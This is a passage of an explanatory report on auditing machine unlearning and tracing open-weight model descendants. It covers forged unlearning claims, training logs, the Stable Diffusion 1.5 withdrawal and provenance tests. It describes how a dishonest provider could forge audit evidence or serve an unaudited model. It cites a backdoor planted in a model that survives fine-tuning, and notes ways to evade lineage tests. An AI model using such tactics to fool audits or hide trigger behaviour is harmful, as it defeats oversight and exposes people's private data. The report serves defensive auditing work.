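If the forgery is perfect, d is zero, and any check accepts the forged service just as often as the honest one. An auditor can make a good forgery harder by asking unexpected questions. The picture list catches only exact copies, so a slightly altered picture might get past it and show that the model had not changed. Company A could also intercept prompts containing the letter's opening lines, but might miss a request written in Portuguese. A broader filter would catch more of these requests, so the auditor would still not know whether the letter was gone from the weights.

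### Looking inside the model

Zhou and colleagues therefore propose checking the model's internal representations instead. For each forgotten picture, their check compares the original model with the submitted one in four ways:

- which internal units respond most strongly
- how far the picture's representation has moved
- which other pictures have the most similar representations
- how well the picture still fits among others of its kind

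Any update changes a model a little everywhere, so the check makes the same measurements on an equal number of retained pictures. It then shuffles the labels "forgotten" and "retained" many times to estimate how large a difference between the groups can arise by chance. The claim passes only if the second-largest of the four differences exceeds what the shuffling normally produces, so that a single odd measurement can't decide the result.

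The check rejected 99.8% of the forgeries for particular pictures and 99.5% of those for whole categories. It accepted 94.9% of genuine unlearning for pictures and 98.9% for categories. This check would be harder to fool because a provider would have to change how the model internally processes the forgotten items while keeping its performance on everything else.

A provider that removes only part of the data has a better chance of passing the check. When the researchers removed three-quarters of the requested pictures, the check still accepted the claim 64.7% of the time, and 84.2% of the time for whole categories. If Company A removed 75 of 100 letters, a similar check might well pass it even if the patient's letter was among the 25 that remained.

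The check also cannot show whether the unlearning method worked. It accepted about 95% of requests to forget particular pictures when the provider used SCRUB. Yoon and colleagues found that names suppressed by SCRUB in a language model came back completely after further training on similar questions. The two experiments used different kinds of model, but they illustrate that confirming a provider ran an unlearning method does not confirm that the information is gone.

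The main tests were all on image classifiers, and it is uncertain how well the check would work on language models. The check requires the original model and some of the retained data. It assumes that the auditor's software reports the submitted model's internal states accurately and that the provider deploys the model it submitted. Company A could submit a properly unlearned model for audit and continue to serve the old one, unless hardware attestation linked the audited weights to the online service.

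Evidence from inside language models has so far mostly counted against unlearning claims. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) found that a simple linear calculation could still recover information about forgotten data from the models' internal representations. They found that the information shared by the original and unlearned models was related to how vulnerable the data was to known reconstruction attacks. Finding no such information would be weaker evidence in favor of such a claim, since Das and Roy's LOCUS models regained their knowledge after a similar test had found almost none.

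### Why the weights cannot prove what data produced them

An auditor with full access to the weights might hope to prove that they came from training without the letters. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that this is impossible in general. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Training is a long series of small updates to the weights, and each update averages the changes suggested by a batch of examples.
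2. Different batches can produce almost exactly the same average change.
3. For every batch that contained the letter, there may therefore be a batch without it that produces almost the same update.
4. If a provider substitutes those batches in its records, it has a plausible account of reaching the same final weights without using the letter.
5. The same weights could therefore come from training with the letter or without it, so they cannot show which happened. An auditor has to examine the procedure.

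The researchers call this substitution "forging". If unlearning only required weights that training without the letter could produce, Company A could claim success without changing its model.

The second premise depends on averaging. Let σ² be the total variance of the updates from single examples, and b the number of examples in a batch. The probability that a batch's average update is at least a distance t from the overall mean is at most:

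σ² / (b × t²)

Doubling the batch size halves this limit. With very large batches, almost every batch's average is close to the mean, so one batch can easily replace another.

Thudi and colleagues tested forging on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. For each update that had used a particular image, they randomly assembled batches without that image and kept the one whose update came closest to the original. With 1,000 images per batch, the distance between the resulting weights and the real ones was about one millionth. It stayed below one ten-thousandth even when they drew the substitutes from only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the training data.

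They describe these as initial results and leave language models to later work. Forging may be harder for a text the model has memorised word for word, because that text has probably affected the weights in ways that ordinary texts would not. Thudi and colleagues suggest that a training run that is easy to forge may leak less about individual examples. The argument is therefore strongest against treating weights as proof, and it may matter less in practice for the letters most likely to leak.

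Certified unlearning compares the probabilities of producing different models, so it does not rely on a single set of weights. The auditor still needs evidence that the provider ran the certified algorithm.

### Training logs and cryptographic proofs

Proof-of-learning is a way of recording a training run so that others can check it. The developer keeps a log of checkpoints, the batches used between them, and settings such as the learning rate. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the next update with the logged batch, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the verifier has to allow a small error.

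Researchers designed these logs to settle who had trained a model. A thief who has only the final weights would find it very hard to invent a plausible series of checkpoints leading to them. Proof-of-unlearning would use the same kind of log to show that the provider had retrained without the letter.

Unlike a thief, a dishonest provider already has a genuine log from the original training run. It can keep every checkpoint and replace only the batches that contained the letter. If the errors are within the verifier's limit, the forged log passes even when the verifier repeats every step. A stricter limit or a better verification scheme might catch a particular forgery, but Thudi and colleagues expect an arms race between forgers and verifiers.

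Checking a log is also expensive. Repeating every update costs about as much as the original training. Repeating even a random 1% of GPT-4's updates would cost more than $1 million, based on Lu and colleagues' estimate. That sample could easily miss a forgery that affected only a few updates. The provider also has to store the checkpoints. A model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so 10,000 checkpoints would need about two petabytes.

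Cryptographic proofs could let an auditor check the training without repeating it. The provider would first publish a commitment to its data, a short string that binds the provider to that data without revealing it. After retraining, the provider would prove that the new weights came from running an agreed program on the committed data with the letters removed. Some of these proofs, called SNARKs, are short and quick to check, and can keep the data and weights secret.

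These proofs are difficult to produce because the provider has to prove the arithmetic of every training step, which takes far more computing than performing it. The provider would also have to do the retraining that approximate unlearning is supposed to avoid, so proving a complete retraining run is not currently realistic for the largest language models. Sharded training would help, because the provider would have to prove the retraining of only one shard. But Zhou and colleagues note that process-based evidence usually depends on compatible algorithms, retained records or special infrastructure, which providers need to plan for before anyone asks them to unlearn something.

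A provider may still be able to forge an unlearning claim with a valid proof. The proof would show which data went into a computation, but the provider could choose substitute batches and then truthfully prove that it computed on them. Thudi and colleagues therefore think that verifiable computing also needs restrictions on where the data comes from. Fixing the order of the batches in advance might also help, since the provider could no longer choose substitutes. Ordinary users would probably lack the resources to verify any of this, so the researchers suggest that a trusted regulator could do it for them.

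A data owner can sometimes prepare evidence before training, for example by adding a hidden trigger to their data and later testing whether the model still responds to it. This would not have helped the patient, who did not know anyone would train a model on her letter. Sarmasarkar and colleagues cite work showing that a dishonest provider can get around such schemes.

### What the person harmed needs to know

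Even if only the procedure can prove unlearning, the patient has good reason to care about the model's behaviour, because she wants to know whether anyone can recover her diagnosis. A flawless record of retraining does not help her if the model reproduces her letter.

A correctly followed procedure can also fail to protect her. If Company A retrains without the known batch of letters but a copy of hers remains elsewhere in the data, the cryptographic proof will be valid and the model may still reveal her letter. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* reports a similar case, in which texts in the retain set preserved the trigger. Checking the procedure would not have revealed the problem, but testing with the trigger phrase exposed the secret immediately.

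However, a model can show evidence of having learned from a record even when nobody can recover that record from it. In the same paper, a statistical test could perfectly distinguish certain secrets from text the model had not seen, but a list of 16 candidate answers contained the right one in only one of 16 cases. Chen, Xu and colleagues add that a single record may have had so little influence on a model that unlearning it is unnecessary.

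A regulator may still need to know whether Company A did what it promised, and records of the procedure are better evidence of that. The patient needs extraction tests run by people who try hard to get the letter out. She may also have reason to worry about membership inference. If all the letters came from an HIV clinic, for instance, just learning that hers was among them would reveal a good deal about her health.

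### The privacy cost of an audit

An audit can create privacy risks. The auditor normally needs a copy of the letter to test for it. Many audits also compare the unlearned model with the original, so Company A has to keep a checkpoint that still reproduces the letter and give the auditor access to that checkpoint.

Audit results can also reveal private information. Tang and colleagues study audits in which the provider and the auditor do not trust each other. A dishonest provider may falsify evidence to avoid unlearning, and a curious auditor may use even limited access to infer sensitive facts about the model and its training data. They use information theory to argue that auditing a model's behaviour reduces privacy. If a test can show whether a model has forgotten one patient's letter, a curious auditor could try it with other people's letters to find out whose were in the training data.

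Deleted data is easier to identify with access to both the original model and its unlearned version. Sarmasarkar and colleagues cite attacks that use the differences between the two to identify or even reconstruct the data. Someone who saved Company A's answers before the repair could compare them with the new model's answers and look for the largest changes, which might point to the records that unlearning was supposed to protect.

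*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) proposes giving the auditor a clear signal that is hidden from ordinary users. It defines auditability as how well a comparison of the original and unlearned models separates forgotten items from retained ones. The paper tested 11 existing methods at three model sizes, and none simultaneously forgot the data, preserved the model's other abilities, resisted membership inference and remained auditable.

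The proposed solution has two parts. After unlearning, GAPWIDEN trains the model further to increase the measurable difference between forgotten and retained items, which an auditor with internal access can detect. GAPVEIL suppresses that difference in the answers users receive. Together they achieved nearly ideal auditability with little leakage, and mostly preserved or improved the results of the original unlearning methods.

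The provider deliberately trains the signal into the model, so it is better evidence that the provider processed the requested items than that their content is gone. The auditor would still need extraction and relearning tests. The protection also depends on the provider controlling the model's answers. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without GAPVEIL and may be able to see which items the provider tried to remove.

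## Released weights and the models built from them

Company A can retrain or replace its own large model, but it can't do the same to the copies of the small model that thousands of people have downloaded. If the small model also memorised the discharge letters, those copies may still reproduce them.

### Why a release is hard to undo

OpenAI could withdraw a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users because they reached the model only through the company's service. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI could not have withdrawn and that users were downloading more than three million times a month. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) describe release as one-directional, because a developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time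 but cannot make an open model closed again.

The argument has three premises:

- Copies of the weights are perfect, and anyone who has one can make more.
- Nobody has a complete list of the people who hold copies.
- The developer has no channel through which it can force a holder to install an update or delete a file.

If all three are true, withdrawing a model from a website stops new downloads from that website and changes nothing else.

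Anyone can confirm that a copy is exact by comparing hashes. Company A could publish the hash of the affected file so that people could check whether they have it, but converting the file to another number format changes its hash, so people with converted copies would wrongly conclude that they were unaffected.

Nobody has a complete list of holders, but the hosting site may know who downloaded the model from it. Hugging Face, the largest host of open models, keeps logs detailed enough that *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) could count at most one download per user per day. With the site's help, Company A might be able to notify many of those users, but it would miss anyone who got the file from a colleague or another website.

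A copy of a very large model is also less useful. Tse and colleagues note that running or fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise. Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights, but argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Neither point helps much with Company A's model, which is small and runs on private machines.

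A more basic difficulty is that released weights have no update channel. Phones and web browsers regularly check with the manufacturer for security fixes and install them, but weights are a data file, which cannot check for updates. Company A could sign a repaired file with a private key. Users who want the repair could then confirm that the file came from Company A and that nobody had altered it, but signing the file would not make anyone install it.

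Some updates would still reach downstream programs, because many of them download a model by name and receive whatever file currently has that name. If Company A replaced the file, those programs could get the repaired version at their next download. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's documentation advises developers to pin one exact version instead. Pinning protects them from later tampering but would also keep the faulty version in use.

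A licence could require users to delete a withdrawn version, but the developer would have to find those users to enforce it. People often fail to pass on even simpler terms. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. The parent model and the one derived from it had different licences in about 15% of 320,065 recorded links. Google's licence for its Gemma models requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement, which restricts certain uses. When derivatives of Gemma had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains those restrictions. Google's terms still apply to a relabelled model, but later users may never learn about them.

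A developer may not need to reach every copy. If most people use whatever version is easiest to get, replacing it in a few places could remove much of the risk. This is plausible because downloads are concentrated, with 2,875 models accounting for about half of all downloads in Longpre and colleagues' data. However, many users do not get their models from the original developer. Among models created in the year to August 2025, those from lmstudio-community, a group that repackages other developers' models, had the largest share of downloads, at 16.4%. Company A could ask a handful of such groups to switch to the repaired version, which would be much easier than finding thousands of users.

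This approach works best when users want the repair. Someone looking for medical secrets would have good reason to keep the unrepaired file, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

### The withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

One well-documented withdrawal began when researchers reported in December 2023 that they had found known images of child sexual abuse through LAION-5B, a public index of more than five billion images and captions. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* names Stable Diffusion among the image generators trained on the dataset. 404 Media reported more than 3,000 suspected instances, about a third of them externally validated.

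LAION, the nonprofit behind the index, took it offline immediately, but models trained on it remained available. Fortune (2023) reported that the Observatory wanted an older version of Stable Diffusion to disappear from all but the most obscure parts of the internet. David Thiel, who wrote the Observatory's report, suggested that legitimate platforms could stop offering it.

Eight months later, Stable Diffusion 1.5 was still on Hugging Face. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) cites more than six million downloads in the previous month. The number of users was probably much smaller, since Longpre and colleagues found that automated software repeatedly downloads old models without really using them.

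Runway, which had published version 1.5, removed it in August 2024. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that this happened days after a researcher asked the company why the model was still public. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained. In the same week, LAION released a version of its index from which it had removed more than 2,000 links to suspected abuse images.

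Copies of version 1.5 remained easy to find. Civitai, another hosting platform, still offered the model and hundreds of derivatives, and told IEEE Spectrum that it would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse. On Hugging Face, Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* page offers an archival copy, described there as having the same hash as Runway's file. It also offers a version converted to a more compact number format, which a platform would miss if it blocked only the original file's hash.

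Other users made further copies, which were still online in mid-2026. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* describes one as a mirror of Runway's withdrawn page. Another, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, reproduces Comfy-Org's archived copy, including its description, so it appears to have been made from that copy.

Many people seem to have used the copies. In Longpre and colleagues' list of the most downloaded models created between August 2024 and August 2025, "stable-diffusion-v1-5" had 2.4% of downloads, second only to the language model DeepSeek-R1, and "stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive" had 1.1%. Their names and dates suggest that both were re-uploaded after Runway removed the original.

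After the removal, software that fetched the model from the old address would have needed changing. In a discussion titled *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 " taken down*, muhammad-mujtaba-ai warned other users that Runway's page had gone and told them to use another copy. But people who already had the file could keep using it, and others could download an identical copy from the same website.

The model's continued availability after Runway withdrew it is weak evidence about what a coordinated ban could do. Runway took down its own page and presented this as routine maintenance, while Hugging Face continued to host other people's copies. If the main platforms had agreed to block the model in every format, casual users would have found it much harder to get, although private copies would have remained.

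### The size and shape of model families

Anyone withdrawing a model also has to deal with the models other people have made from it. These include fine-tunes, compressed versions, merges of several models, and adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that users load alongside the original. Laufer and colleagues mapped how models on Hugging Face derive from one another.

IBM's Granite 3.1 family has 147 models across five generations. The original model has 18 direct children: five fine-tunes and 13 compressed versions. Only two of them, both fine-tunes, have descendants.

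Large families also tend to be broad rather than deep, with many models made directly from one original, although some lines of descent reach nearly 40 generations. Laufer and colleagues' counts for fine-tunes show how quickly the numbers fall:

| Recorded ancestry | Fine-tuned models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least a parent | 191,072 | 100% |
| At least a grandparent | 40,922 | 21% |
| At least a great-grandparent | 10,965 | 6% |

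This shape helps a developer warn people about a fault in an original model, because most of the recorded fine-tunes were made directly from an original and name it as their parent. But the map includes only relationships that uploaders recorded. It also shows different sizes of a model as separate families if the developer released each as an original. Company A's small model would probably appear without any link to the large one, so its users might not realise that a fault in the large model concerned them.

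A warning on the original model's page may not reach the pages of models built from it. Models on Hugging Face can have a model card, which describes how the model works and what its risks are. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's card was on average about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30% of derived models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Roughly a third of all models had no card. When records are missing, researchers can sometimes infer a model's parent from its weights or answers, but someone has to suspect a connection and test for it.

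### How far public warnings travelled

Nguyen and colleagues studied what happens to models after a public security warning. They started with 16,977 models on Hugging Face that the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026, and looked for them in public code, software packages, derived models and hosted applications.

The flags mostly concern unsafe files and model architectures. Some file formats, for example, can hide instructions that run on a user's computer when a program opens the model. The study shows how poorly warnings reach the people who build on a model, but it cannot show how a memorised letter spreads through a model family, because these problems are not behaviour that a model learned from its training data.

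| Where the researchers looked | Flagged models found | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 references in 5,040 projects |
| Projects that produce software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Recorded parents of fine-tuned models | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derivatives |
| Applications hosted on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

One model that classifies text as positive or negative was flagged for its file format. It had more than 655,000 downloads, appeared in 449 projects and 82 hosted applications, and had 24 fine-tuned versions. Developers had switched only four of those versions to a safer format, although this repair is simple compared with removing something a model has learned.

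A reference in code does not prove that anyone runs the model. The most frequently referenced flagged model was a tiny test model that developers use mainly for automated software checks. The researchers therefore looked more closely at how some of the projects loaded flagged models. Of 554 relevant loading paths, 553 met the conditions for the flaw that Protect AI had reported. In the recurring patterns, the researchers found no code that verified a model's hash or origin, and the loading software did not warn developers that a model was on the list. Tools for ordinary software packages already give such warnings.

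The totals may be too low, because the search missed private code and model names that programs assemble while running. They also come from one point in time, so they do not show whether developers chose a model before or after Protect AI flagged it. Nearly four-fifths of the flagged models appeared in no public project, but this is poor evidence that the warnings worked. More than half of all models on Hugging Face had fewer than 200 downloads in Longpre and colleagues' data. Many of the flagged models may therefore never have had users to warn.

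A security company can publish the name of an unsafe file and explain exactly what is wrong with it, but if Company A published enough of the discharge letters for outsiders to test their models, it would expose the patients again.

### Whether descendants inherit the fault

Of the models built from released weights, compressed versions are the most likely to keep a fault. Compression stores each weight less precisely but is meant to leave the model's answers unchanged, so a compressed version can probably still reproduce a text that the original reproduces readily. In the Granite family, most of the models built directly from the originals are compressed versions.

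Fine-tuning changes a model more, but it may not remove unwanted behaviour. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) planted a hidden behaviour in a model and then fine-tuned the model on an unrelated task. The behaviour still appeared in about 40% of attempts to trigger it. The model's accuracy on the new task was 91.55%, almost the same as the 91.68% for a model that started without the hidden behaviour, so an ordinary performance check would not have revealed the problem.

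The researchers designed this behaviour to be hard to notice, and the figure comes from one new task. The survival rate could be very different for an accidental fault. The result still refutes the assumption that further training on something else will remove a problem from a model.

There seems to be little direct evidence on how often memorised text survives in the fine-tuned models that people publish. The relearning experiments suggest that a model built from Company A's small model could stop reciting the letters when used for its new task, while its weights still held them.

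Evidence on ordinary faults is similarly incomplete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that developers who build on open models inherit flaws such as vulnerability to adversarial attacks, but it describes a general risk and gives no rate. There is better evidence that fine-tuning can undo a repair. Tse and colleagues cite research in which training on harmless, commonly used data weakened a model's safeguards.

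Company A can reduce this uncertainty by downloading the most popular descendants and giving each one the same held-out prompts as the original small model. A descendant that recites a letter has inherited the problem. A clean result would be weaker evidence, and private descendants would remain untested.

### What outsiders can do with open weights

Company A cannot recall its small model because it released the weights, but the release also gives other people white-box access without asking permission. Many of the experiments that exposed weak unlearning used open models such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Researchers could not have done most of that work through a chat service.

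Tse and colleagues argue that this access lets outsiders find where a model's behaviour differs from its developer's claims, and testers use the same tools as attackers. Their framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open models and so has an interest in the argument. The unlearning experiments independently support the argument.

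A downloaded model also stays the same until its holder changes it. A hospital that tests a copy today can run the same copy next year, whereas users of an online service may not notice when the provider replaces the model. If the developer is slow to act, the hospital can add its own filters or retrain the model, and share the repaired version with others. The hospital can also run the model locally, so it does not have to send patient records to another company.

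These advantages are greatest for faults that users want to fix, such as wrong answers or bias, and smaller when the model contains a secret that someone wants to extract. A person with the weights can try millions of prompts without leaving any record at Company A, and needs only one working copy. Repairs by outsiders, like those by the developer, protect only the people who adopt them.

Outsiders may also not know what to look for, because most developers of open models release the weights without the training data. Longpre and colleagues found that models with available training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but 39% in 2025. Researchers could inspect every weight in Company A's small model and still have no reason to test it for hospital letters.

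Developers therefore have the best chance of containing a fault before they release the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* discusses staged deployment, in which a developer gives people limited access before publishing the weights. Company A could have offered the small model through its own service for several months while outside testers tried to extract training data. If they had found the letters, Company A could have withdrawn the model and retrained it without them before anyone had a copy.

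## Tracing which models descend from which

Company A needs a list of the models built on its small model before it can warn the people who made them. It can start with declared provenance, which is what uploaders say about where their models came from. Many uploaders say nothing or get it wrong, so Company A may also have to infer provenance by comparing the models.

### What uploaders declare

An uploader on Hugging Face can name a model's parent in a field called base_model. According to Hugging Face's documentation, the site shows this parent on the model's page and lets users search for everything made from it. The site also infers whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a compressed version, unless the uploader specifies this. The field is part of the model card, which Hugging Face's *Building a model card* describes as optional. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026)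 point out in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* that nothing checks whether the entry is correct. Uploaders can cause errors without bad intent by forgetting the field or re-uploading someone else's model without it.

Digital signatures are more reliable, but they don't show which model another was derived from. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announces a tool that checks only a model's files against a signature and the signer's claimed identity. Google (2023) therefore recommends adding a signed record of how a build system produced the files, including everything that went into them. Such a record could name the parent model, but someone who fine-tunes a model on a private machine doesn't have to produce one.

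A bill of materials lists the components of software, and can also list a model's parents. Sharif, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, notes that two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, record a model's lineage without any cryptographic verification. Work to combine such records with signatures is under way. OpenSSF, an open-source security group, plans to add details such as training data sources to its signature format, and the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) describes how to move towards tamper-proof records. A tamper-proof record can still be wrong, because false statements can be signed too.

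### Checking the labels against the weights

In November 2026, Ritch (2026), in *Spanner*, checked 101 parent labels on Hugging Face by comparing the models' weights. The method describes each layer by how it relates the tokens that the models have in common, which makes it possible to compare models of different sizes. It treats these descriptions as directions in a space with very many dimensions and measures the angle between one model's directions and the other's:

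D = arccos(overlap / √(r₁ × r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the numbers of independent directions in the two models, and the overlap measures how many they share. For example, if someone deletes four of a model's 28 layers and leaves the other 24 unchanged, D should be arccos(24 / √(28 × 24)), or 0.388. Ritch measured the same value. The distance is zero for identical models and close to a right angle, about 1.571 radians, for unrelated ones.

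| Relationship between two models | Typical distance D |
|---|---|
| Original and 8-bit compressed version | 0.020 |
| Original and fine-tune | 0.141 |
| Original and 4-bit compressed version | 0.258 |
| Original and version with extensive further training | 1.441 |
| Original and version cut down, then retrained by distillation | 1.565 |
| Independent models from different developers | 1.568 |

The check's results conflicted with two of the 101 labels. Both models were 1.5706 from their listed parents, as far apart as unrelated models. But cutting a model down and retraining it can produce nearly the same distance, and one of the two appears from its name to be half the size of its listed parent. Ritch does not claim that the labels are definitely wrong. The set mixed official releases with community models and was not a random sample, so two in 101 is not an estimate of the error rate across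 the site.

Other models were labeled with a close relative of their likely parent. Eight models listed as descendants of Qwen3-1.7B were at a distance of 0.287 from it, but only 0.003 to 0.004 from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the version before post-training. If Company A had released both a faulty and a repaired version of its small model, an uploader who made this kind of error would either alarm users needlessly or reassure them falsely.

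The distance is the same in both directions, so it cannot show which model came first. Measuring it also requires the weights of both models, so it cannot be used on descendants available only through an online service.

### Using the order of the training data

A stronger test uses a record of the order of the original model's training data, which only its developer is likely to have. Language models memorize recent training text slightly better than older text, and later training does not completely erase the difference. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) compare this to a palimpsest, a parchment on which traces of earlier writing remain under the new.

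Suppose Company A finds a medical chatbot on Hugging Face with no listed parent. The hypothesis it tries to refute, known as the null hypothesis, is that the chatbot is independent of Company A's training run. The test has five steps:

1. Company A picks a large random sample of passages from its training data and looks up when its model saw each one.
2. It measures the probability that the chatbot gives to each passage.
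3. It divides this by the probability from a reference model known to be independent, because some passages are easier to predict than others for any model.
4. It ranks the passages by this ratio and by their place in the training order, and calculates the correlation between the two rankings.
5. It works out how often chance alone would produce a correlation at least that high. This probability is the p-value.

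The statistic in step 4 is Spearman's rank correlation. If no two passages tie, it is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of passages and d is the difference between a passage's two ranks. The result is 1 if the rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to zero if they are unrelated. A positive correlation means the chatbot predicts passages from late in Company A's training unusually well.

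Kuditipudi and colleagues typically found correlations between 0.001 and 0.1, far too small to notice in a handful of passages. But with 100,000 passages, chance would produce a correlation of 0.02 less than once in a billion tries. In one comparison using 20 million tokens, adding a closely matched reference model lowered the p-value from 0.21 to 8 × 10^−20.

### Why shuffling gives an exact p-value

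Developers normally shuffle their training data, so the order Company A used was one of many equally likely orders. If the chatbot is independent of Company A's training run, that order had no effect on the probabilities the chatbot assigns to the passages, and it should correlate with them no better than any other random order.

Company A could make 99 random orders and calculate the correlation for each. If the null hypothesis is true, the real order's correlation is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 results, so it has exactly a one in 100 chance of coming first. With m random orders, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(m + 1). A p-value of one in 100 million would require about 100 million random orders, so the researchers instead use a standard formula for how rank correlations vary by chance.

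This reasoning makes no assumptions about the chatbot's training data. The p-value would be valid even if another developer had trained the chatbot on exactly the same web pages as Company A's model, as long as that developer had shuffled them separately. The researchers confirmed this with two Pythia models, open models made for research, that had been trained independently on largely the same text. The test found almost no correlation between one model's predictions and the other's training order.

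### Results and limits of the training-order test

Kuditipudi and colleagues tried the test on more than 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models with public training data. The p-value was at most about one in 100 million in all but six cases. Four of the six were fine-tunes of the smallest Pythia model they tested, and three of those had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. One of the six had a p-value of 0.64, which an unrelated model could easily produce. A high p-value therefore does not rule out that a model is a descendant.

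The test also found a probable labelling error in a model that researchers often use. According to its documentation, pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on a dataset with duplicate documents removed. Its predictions did not correlate significantly with the order of that dataset, but they did correlate with the order of the version that still contained duplicates (p ≈ 10^−60).

A match shows that a model depends on a particular training order, which usually means that it inherited weights from that training run. Pythia is an exception because its developers trained models of several sizes on the same data in the same order. The researchers found that four sizes matched one order, although none descends from another. For Company A, a match with the large model's training order could mean that the chatbot came from the large model or from its compressed version. The compressed version would be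 the more likely source because it is the only one the company released.

The test can work through an online service, even one that returns only text. Using a single sampled answer for each of three million passages, the test produced a p-value of 1.6 × 10^−4 for one OLMo model. The researchers estimate that a typical test costs about $180 at OpenAI's May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini.

A record of the training order is harder to provide. Company A cannot run the test unless it kept this record or can reconstruct it. An outside reviewer needs the record too, but developers may not want to reveal their training data for commercial or copyright reasons. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of only part of the data, such as Wikipedia articles. This would suit Company A because a reviewer could identify descendants without seeing the discharge letters.

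### Comparing answers and rebuilding families

Without such records, testers often look for models that give similar answers. This can be misleading because models trained on the same data also tend to answer alike. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compared the 20 tokens that each model ranked most likely to come next after 250 short prompts. On a scale from 0 to 1, models trained on identical data with no shared weights had an average similarity of 0.48. Fine-tunes and their original models scored 0.39, and models with no documented relationship scored 0.22.

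Wu and colleagues searched for the parents of five models. Their method ranked the correct parent first for one model and second for the other four, so it is better at finding the right family than the exact parent.

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) reduces this problem by using questions on which the original model makes unusual mistakes. The researchers look for multiple-choice questions to which the model consistently gives the same wrong answer, whatever the order of the options, and to which an unrelated model rarely gives that answer. A suspect that repeats many of these mistakes is probably a relative. On 770 pairs of models, the test found 87.8% of the related pairs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The researchers describe the scores as statistical evidence and say they should not be the sole basis for attributing a model.

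A model may also have several ancestors, for instance if someone fine-tuned a model that was itself a fine-tune. In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe a method that returns a set of likely ancestors instead of a single best match. It measures how much each candidate's answers differ from the suspect's, and tests whether the closest candidate is closer than chance would explain. If so, it moves that candidate into the set and repeats the test on the rest, stopping when no remaining candidate passes. With enough prompts, the set should contain every true ancestor in the pool at least 95% of the time. They tested the method on 455 models from Hugging Face. When two of 50 candidates were real ancestors, it found both 96% of the time and returned 2.1 candidates on average.

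These comparisons of answers don't show which model came first. This matters because a fault passes from parent to child, and a parent can be sound even if its child is faulty. Ogawa and colleagues infer the direction from the tasks each model was fine-tuned on. A child should keep the improvements its parent gained from fine-tuning and add one of its own. In 25 small artificial families, their main method identified the correct parent 74% of the time using examples from the fine-tuning data, and 56% of the time using similar examples that the models had not trained on.

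Someone may also lie about a model's parent to gain credit or to hide copying. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a trusted authority settle such disputes by checking whether the difference between the two models' weights accounts for the difference in their knowledge.

These methods make quite different assumptions:

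| Type of test | What the tester needs | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Training order | The developer's records and many queries to the suspect | The developer shuffled its data |
| Weight distance | The weights of both models | Nobody has altered the weights to hide the relationship |
| Repeated mistakes | Answers from the suspect, and the original model's word probabilities | The suspect's provider does not detect the questions or change the answers |
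| Set of ancestors | Answers from the suspect and every candidate | The real ancestors are among the candidates |
| Directed family tree | Word probabilities from every model | No model in the family is missing, and the tester knows all the fine-tuning tasks |
| Authority's check | Both models' weights and the parent's starting weights | The authority can legally obtain the suspect's weights, and the owner's evidence is genuine |

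Company A could probably meet the conditions for the first two tests when examining public models. It could not meet the condition for a complete family tree, because some of the small model's descendants are on private machines. Anyone running a descendant behind an online service could try to evade the test based on repeated mistakes, for example by changing its answers to well-known multiple-choice questions.

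### False matches in a large search

A false-alarm rate that seems low when comparing one pair of models can be far too high when screening every model on a website. Suppose Company A screens the 1.86 million models that Laufer and colleagues examined. If hardly any of them are descendants, the expected number of false matches is about 1.86 million times the false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | Expected false matches |
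|---|---|
| 1% | 18,600 |
| 0.1% | 1,860 |
| One in 100 million (10^−8) | 0.02 |

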